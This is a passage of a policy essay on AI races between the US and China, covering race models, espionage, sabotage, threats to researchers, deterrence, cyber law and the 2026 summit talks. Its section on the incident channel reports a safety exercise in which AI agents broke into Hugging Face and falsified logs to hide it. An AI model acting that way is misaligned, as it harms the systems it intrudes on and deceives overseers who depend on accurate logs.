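Emery-Xu and colleagues adapted the model to two states and added luck, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but can still lose. How much a higher score helps depends on what they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77% at 6, and 98% at 20.

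In one model of the race, perfect espionage is one way both states could come to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. The dangerous effect is stronger only when small leads are highly decisive, which in the model's main comparison means a decisiveness value above about 6. Otherwise, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when those capabilities are secret.

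They illustrate this with the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, with perhaps hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only four, compared with about 40 of their own. Better intelligence might have prevented some of the American build-up, but learning the truth did not stop it, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles. Their example of the opposite effect is the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, when the Americans learned that the Soviets were slightly ahead and sped up.

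Both cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they don't test it. No one knows how decisive a small lead in AI would be. It would probably matter most once AI had taken over research, and spies would also have the most alarming news to report at that point.

### RAND's game of normal and accelerated development

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a prize, and the second gets a smaller one. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents risks such as war or losing control of the AI.

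Suppose the first prize is worth 100 and the second 40. If both countries develop at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If one accelerates while the other develops normally, its chance rises to 70% and its rival's falls to 30%. Accelerating alone therefore adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of winning an extra 60, an expected gain of 12.

- If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
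- If the shared cost is 15, neither gains by accelerating alone. Both can develop at the normal speed as long as each trusts the other to do so. This is a coordination game.

In a version with many rounds, the countries can also hold back because each threatens to accelerate if the other does. This works better when AGI seems far away, because a country that breaks the truce then has more to lose. It also requires that each country can detect what the other is doing.

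Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many limits to their game. It has only two countries, which agree about the risks and rewards, and exactly one of them is certain to build AGI. It leaves out advantages of coming second, such as learning from the leader, and neither country can spy on or attack the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models shared risks that build up over time, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

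### Does theft make the leader less careful?

Theft looks much less harmful in RAND's game. If the second country can steal enough to raise its prize from 40 to 70, a country that accelerates alone gains only 6 (0.2 × 30). That is less than the shared cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

The two models give different answers because theft can shrink both the lead and the prize for winning. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, theft would also reduce enmity, meaning what the loser stands to lose, if the loser could share in the winner's success. If theft halved the lead to 0.2 and enmity to 0.25, the leader's safety would stay at 0.8. Theft makes the leader less careful only if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity.

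*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, suggests that the follower's hostility also matters. A moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, so theft could lead it to use the technology sooner. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same research found that a wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies, presumably because a desperate follower gambles. In that case, theft could make the follower more careful by narrowing the gap.

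A thief can also make the leader's caution less worthwhile by running the stolen model carelessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which the loser's safety matters too. With an enmity of 0.8 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, states choose 40% less safety when both sides' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count, unless they would have chosen complete safety in the winner-only case. They choose less because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but controls only half the risk.

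Competition among American laboratories already limits the time they can spend on safety, so Chinese theft probably reduces their caution less than it would if China were their only competitor. A laboratory that is eight months ahead of China but two months ahead of an American competitor has only two months to spare. Theft would matter more if the US government coordinated a pause among American companies, because their lead over China would then limit how long they could pause.

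Stolen methods should affect both safety and the motive to attack for longer than stolen weights would. Overall, theft probably makes the follower less likely to attack, but it could increase or reduce safety.

### Spying as inspection and as preparation

If rivals haven't agreed on inspections, spying may be their only way to check what is happening inside each other's laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, explain why such checks matter, using a model in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what the safety research can handle.

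The firms can sometimes hold each other back without government involvement, if the risk is high enough. This becomes harder if they can hide their progress for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, spies who discover a rival's progress sooner make restraint easier. Spies could also reassure a government that a suspected crash programme doesn't exist.

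A spy who can read a laboratory's training systems may also be able to corrupt them. If the laboratory finds the spy, it can't easily tell whether the aim was to count chips, copy code or prepare sabotage for a later crisis. A cautious government would assume sabotage and might prepare an attack of its own.

Spying is less threatening when it relies on satellite pictures of data centres or estimates of their power use, which reveal something about a programme without giving anyone the means to sabotage it. A government that mainly wants information could stay out of training clusters and power systems, though it would then struggle to learn whether people still direct the research.

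Spying is a poor substitute for inspection because a state that catches its rival breaking a promise often can't prove it without exposing a source. The rival may also plant false information.

A laboratory that discovers spies will usually become more secretive, and outsiders will then know less about its progress. Even successful spying can therefore eventually leave both countries less well informed. Secrecy also makes it harder to hold a public debate about the risks, according to Rendall and colleagues. On balance, watching from a distance probably makes an attack less likely, while breaking into training systems probably makes one more likely.

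### Killing or seizing researchers

The arguments for espionage don't apply to killing researchers. The attacker learns nothing from killing a researcher and doesn't catch up by doing it. The delay would probably be short, so even a state indifferent to the victims would gain little. If the killing raised the power that the state in the example could keep from 20 to 22, it would make sense only if the expected harm to the state were below 2, and the risk of war with a nuclear power is a far greater harm than that.

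A state can stop a cyberattack as part of a settlement, but it can't bring back a researcher it has killed. Killing a researcher therefore removes a possible concession from later talks. It also gives the victim's government a strong domestic reason to retaliate, most obviously by killing one of the attacker's own researchers. The United States and China both have prominent AI experts who live as ordinary civilians, so neither could expect to be the only one killing researchers.

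Seizing a researcher is partly reversible because the captor can release them. This makes it more tempting, since the captor can bargain over the release. But the prisoner can't get back the months they lost, and the captor keeps any information its interrogators obtained. The other state may also seize someone to exchange. After a few cases, researchers would stop travelling, and the two countries would lose one of their few remaining ways to learn about each other's work on safety.

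Mueller notes that threats of retaliation are weakest against an attacker that expects to stay hidden. When killings are hidden, a government might also respond to one that never happened. In a crisis, for example, a government that believed one of the circulating lists of dead scientists could start a round of killings.

### Making attack pointless

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published at RAND in April 2026, draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry better able to withstand an attack and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI could give a rival.

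In the earlier example, a more resilient AI industry makes a rival's attack less likely to succeed. Better defences against the rival's future weapons mean that a losing state can expect to keep more than 20 units. A state that expects to survive losing the race has less reason to attack before it loses.

The strategy works best against high-cost attacks. The attack in the example costs 20 units and prevents a loss of 30, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20/30, or about 67%. A covert cyberattack that prevents the same loss but costs 2 units is worthwhile if its chance is above 2/30, or about 7%. To make that attack not worthwhile, a laboratory would have to stop about 93% of attempts, and no laboratory can be confident of doing that against a capable state. Mueller argues more generally that low-cost attacks are worth trying even if they will probably fail.

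Protection is also expensive, and defenders have to pay for most of it in advance. Attackers can look for whatever is left unprotected, and private companies may refuse to pay for measures they consider unnecessary. But RAND argues in a separate paper that resilience can become a national advantage if harmful AI incidents grow more common. That makes the cost easier to justify for measures that also protect against accidents and criminals.

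Better protection can even frighten the other side, because the security measures that stop saboteurs also stop spies. If China loses access to American methods, it may again expect to fall to 20 instead of keeping 35. Mueller recognises that a state can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction choose vulnerability, while Rideout chooses protection. A well-protected leader could offer reassurance in other ways, such as through diplomatic channels.

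Mazarr proposes what he calls a Resilient Equilibrium, which combines protection with a mutual promise not to attack. The United States and China could also work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and prepare the whole of society to cope with attacks and accidents.

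Some of these elements conflict. Mazarr warned that under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction each state would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, but his own plan calls for learning as much as possible about Chinese AI. Beijing could easily see that as preparation for an attack, whatever Washington had promised. Both countries may also continue to cut corners on safety if they insist on keeping up with each other, even if neither plans to attack.

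Mazarr admits that rivals trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan also depends on AI progressing gradually, as he expects. If superintelligence comes suddenly, a frightened state might break its promise. Resilience would still be useful, because it doesn't depend on the rival's good faith.

### How belief in a first-mover advantage drives the danger

Each of these calculations depends on how much worse losing is than winning. This gap is the fall from 50 to 20 in the example of the preventive attack, the enmity in the first two race models, and the difference between the prizes in RAND's game. Nobody can measure the gap in advance, so governments have to act on what they believe it to be.

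Suppose the state in the example thinks it might stay at 50 instead of falling to 20. If it puts the chance of the fall at 50%, waiting is worth 35 on average, which is better than an attack that leaves it with 30. If it puts the chance at 80%, waiting is worth only 26, so attacking is better, even though its rival's programme is the same in both cases.

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to think that a losing state would keep more than 20. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not make it safe to invade a well-armed nuclear state, or to coerce it over its most important interests. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that the United States has about 15 times Russia's economic output but still can't impose its will on Russia. Nobody can rehearse a first strike, and an attacker who missed a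 single submarine might face up to 200 warheads.

The competition may be more dangerous if AI improves faster than states can adapt. A country might use AI to find a rival's mobile missiles without the rival noticing. The rival might attack because it feared the country could do this, even if the advantage would last only a year or two.

Fear of losing also makes states rush. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a decisive advantage is less likely than many supporters of racing assume, partly because theft and the threat of attack make a large lead harder to build. If leaders accepted this, they would have less reason to race or to attack.

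*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes a preventive attack on AI more tempting. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their research that people who convince governments that AI will be extremely powerful may help them prepare, but may also make an attack more likely.

In RAND's game, a government has more reason to accelerate if it believes the prize for winning is larger, and less if it believes the shared danger is larger. Warnings that careless development would harm the winner too should therefore make rushing less attractive, although a frightened government might still attack a rival that refused to slow down. Claims that the winner will dominate the world make both rushing and attacking more tempting. Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but concedes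 that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it and are heard more than the government.

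## Agreements, restraint and protection

Governments have little control over how much a rival fears losing the competition, but they can agree not to take certain actions against each other. International law is a weak starting point for such agreements because it barely restricts spying, and how it applies to much sabotage is disputed.

### What the law says about spying and sabotage

No treaty bans espionage in peacetime. States punish foreign spies under their own laws but also employ spies, and they rarely claim that spying itself breaks international law. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by legal experts on how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though a state's methods may be. On this view, spies who copied a rival's model weights would break the victim country's criminal law but probably not international law.

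A cyber operation that burned down a data centre could count as a use of force, which the UN Charter bans, just as a missile strike would. States disagree about milder operations. France and the African Union hold that breaking into computers on another state's territory can violate its sovereignty even if it causes no damage. Britain has said since 2018 that there is no separate rule against violating sovereignty, and that an operation short of force is unlawful only if it coerces a state in matters that are its own to decide. The American position is closer to Britain's, while China claims broad sovereignty over networks on its territory.

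The Tallinn Manual records that most of its experts thought a cyber operation violates a state's sovereignty if it causes physical damage there, and they accepted that causing a loss of function sometimes does too. They could not agree about operations that cause neither. Corrupting a training run may be one of these, since the chips still work afterwards.

In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should not knowingly damage each other's critical infrastructure. The norm is voluntary, and each state decides what it considers critical.

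### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

In September 2015, the United States and China made a more specific promise about theft. In 2014, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and by the summer of 2015 Washington was reportedly ready to impose sanctions. *A New Old Threat* describes how Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official to negotiate before the sanctions could overshadow President Xi Jinping's visit.

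In 2015, the United States and China each promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". That wording appears in both the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The two governments also agreed to help with each other's investigations, hold talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The agreement did not provide for inspections or penalties.

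The pledge did not cover theft by companies acting without their government's knowledge. It also left either state free to steal a company's secrets for military or intelligence reasons. Lin (2018) argues in *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* that both governments wanted to keep that option.

Chinese hacking of American companies declined. The security firm FireEye examined 182 compromises of American targets by 72 Chinese groups. It counted more than 60 intrusions in February 2013 and only a handful by spring 2016, according to a Washington Post report quoted by China Digital Times (2016). Much of the decline came before the pledge, though accounts of FireEye's data differ on how much. The firm's article in The Cipher Brief suggests that about two dozen operations were still active when the presidents met. MIT Technology Review reports a drop from just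 over 70 attacks a month in September 2013 to 10 by the start of September 2015. If "a handful" means five, between two thirds and nine tenths of the decline came before the pledge, depending on the account.

There are several explanations for it:

- China was reorganising its military hackers and moving the work to its civilian intelligence service, whose hackers are harder to catch. Some of the decline may therefore have been in detection.
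- American pressure was working. The early start doesn't rule this out, because Washington began complaining publicly in 2013.
- Some hackers switched to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.

The sample was also small, as a sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor. But Lin cites a 2018 American counterintelligence report that still put Chinese activity below its pre-pledge level. The pledge probably reinforced a decline that had other causes.

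The 2015 US-China agreement on espionage has no clear end date. In spring 2018 the US trade office accused China of violating it, but in July the State Department was still monitoring compliance (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported.

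Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the hacking resumed. China may have intended all along to keep hacking without getting caught. Or it may have seen little reason to keep its promise once the United States imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

### What a pledge on AI theft would need

The 2015 wording would do little to protect AI models. A state could nearly always say it wanted a frontier model for national security, since the same model can be used to serve customers and to look for flaws in an enemy's software. An AI pledge would have to list the assets it protects, such as the weights of unreleased models, and forbid stealing them for any purpose.

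Beijing would give up more than Washington if both promised not to steal model weights. Chinese companies publish many of their weights, so Washington would lose little, while Beijing would lose a possible way to catch up. Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as looser chip controls, but Washington has been tightening them. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that a rule tightening the controls took effect on the day the two presidents met in November 2026.

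Compliance would also be harder to check than in 2015. Porter (2017) suggests in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* that private security firms could help make such agreements workable. These firms can spot a trend across dozens of intrusions even if they miss many, but one undetected theft of model weights could defeat the purpose of an AI pledge. Laboratories would first need to become much better at detecting theft.

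A promise by Beijing to stop Chinese companies from using fake accounts to distill American models would be easier to check, because American companies can see the requests. But Beijing would have to police its own companies and slow their progress.

### The talks of September and November 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but neither has publicly promised not to steal or sabotage it. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The American list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "AI". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

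| What they reportedly agreed or supported | Who reported it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both | Written lists, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both | Written lists, September |
| Keeping AI under human control | China | Written account of Xi's remarks, November |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | United States | Trump's remarks, 20 November |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | United States | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interview, 20 November |

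Trump gave no details of the guardrails, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement Bessent described. If his account is right, the agreement goes further than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden said humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

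Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation on "super intelligence". Neither account mentions the new dialogue or the incident channel.

Theft of AI secrets, sabotage of AI projects and the safety of researchers do not appear in either September list or in either of Xinhua's accounts. The leaders may have raised them privately. Asia Times had expected intellectual property to be high on the September agenda. In November, though, Bessent said the leaders had not discussed a current spying allegation involving Nvidia's former chief executive and a Chinese woman, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China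 calls the allegation groundless.

Before the September summit, Bessent said officials had discussed AI agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Both governments can discuss these dangers without accusing each other.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If agents did that to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for American espionage. An early warning with technical details would make Beijing more likely to believe it was an accident.

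The channel would help less with deliberate attacks, because the government responsible can deny them. But a government that suspects sabotage could at least ask questions before retaliating, and might learn that a failed training run has an innocent explanation.

Much of the channel has not yet been set up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

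### Promises to leave researchers and facilities alone

The two governments could also promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, as Mazarr proposes.

| Promise | Would a breach come to light? | What each side would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Not to kill, abduct or threaten researchers | Usually, though perhaps not who did it | Very little |
| Not to bomb or disable data centres | Almost always | A last resort against a dangerous project |
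| Not to corrupt training | Often not | A quiet way to slow a rival |

A promise not to kill researchers would be the easiest to make, since killing them would gain a state very little and is already illegal in peacetime. Extending it to arrests and questioning would be harder, because both governments consider these ordinary law enforcement. But leaving them out would create a loophole, since a state can arrest a researcher on a pretext.

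Such a promise would be more useful if it required each government to share its findings when a researcher from the other country dies or disappears on its territory. China could then have asked for the findings on Wang Danhao's death in Michigan. Reliable information might also keep a government from retaliating over a rumour that its scientists were murdered. But the promise would prevent few killings if, as the evidence suggests, neither state is killing the other's AI researchers.

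A promise to spare data centres would matter more but require a greater sacrifice, because it would rule out the threat that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would probably doubt its own ability to keep the promise. India and Pakistan set a partial precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. A similar list of AI sites would reveal little about the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, but a smaller site on the list might become a target if the agreement collapsed.

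Many data centres serve both companies and armed forces. A state at war would be unlikely to spare one that was helping the enemy choose missile targets, so a promise not to attack data centres is more realistic for peacetime. Because a missile strike in peacetime would be an act of war anyway, the promise's main benefit would be to rule out cyberattacks that a government might otherwise consider mild enough to risk.

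Neither side could have much confidence in a ban on sabotaging AI training, because a planted fault can look like an accidental bug. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the code that each laboratory most wants to protect.

### Three ways to protect researchers

A government can protect its researchers without waiting for a rival's agreement. In July 2025, Frazier proposed three ways for the United States to do this:

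- a voluntary programme modelled on witness protection, which could offer guards or help researchers move to a city with stronger police;
- subsidies for laboratories that improve security for their staff;
- arrangements for laboratories to share travel plans, worrying emails and suspicious activity with the FBI and other agencies.

Frazier puts the annual cost of witness protection at a little more than $80,000 a person, and accepts that protecting people who refuse to become anonymous would cost more. The difference could be large, because guarding someone around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time guards. At an assumed $100,000 per guard, this would cost $420,000 a year.

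He considers the expense worthwhile because top researchers are so valuable, but the benefit also depends on how likely an attack is. If losing a researcher would cost the country $100 million, spending $80,000 a year on protection is worthwhile if it cuts the annual risk of that loss by at least one in 1,250. A programme covering 1,000 researchers would have to prevent almost one loss a year to justify its cost, or about four at the higher price. No state is publicly known to have killed anyone over their AI work, so permanent guards for hundreds of people look like poor value. Guards make more sense for someone who has received a specific threat, whoever made it.

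Subsidies raise fewer concerns about civil liberties, as Frazier notes, but companies already have good reasons to protect their most valuable staff, so public money might mostly replace what they would have spent anyway. Subsidies would do more for start-ups and universities. Sharing information is probably the best value of the three, because it is cheap and also helps against phishing, recruitment and coercion, which are much better documented than killings.

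Since Frazier made his proposal, no government is publicly known to have set up a programme like the first. The US government and the laboratories have focused on protecting models and secrets, through measures such as Trump's June 2026 order and Anthropic's new computing clusters. Some companies also protect people. OpenAI was advertising for an "executive protection operator" in 2025, and Intel took steps to protect its staff in the Middle East after Iran's threats.

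### When protection becomes surveillance

To protect researchers, officials need to know where they are going, whom they meet and who has contacted them. A government that distrusts its researchers could use the same information to control them.

Frazier illustrates this with Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist who travelled the world to study agriculture. His own government began keeping a record of his activities in 1929 because it suspected him of conspiring with its opponents at home. Soviet officials seized him during a trip in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

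China's travel rules for AI experts are far milder, but they also combine protection with control. They reduce the risk that Washington will have an executive arrested abroad, and they make it harder for executives and researchers to resign and emigrate.

An American programme could also go wrong if researchers were afraid to report threats. A Chinese-born researcher might not report a threat against relatives in China if the FBI could use the report to investigate the researcher. That fear would be reasonable after the China Initiative, and it might make the people most exposed to coercion especially reluctant to ask for help.

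Frazier wants any programme to have some transparency and clear accountability, and suggests consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog. It would also help to keep travel plans and reports of threats away from immigration officials, limit prosecutors' access to them, and delete them once the danger has passed. Researchers should be able to leave the programme without losing their jobs or security clearances, since otherwise it would not really be voluntary.
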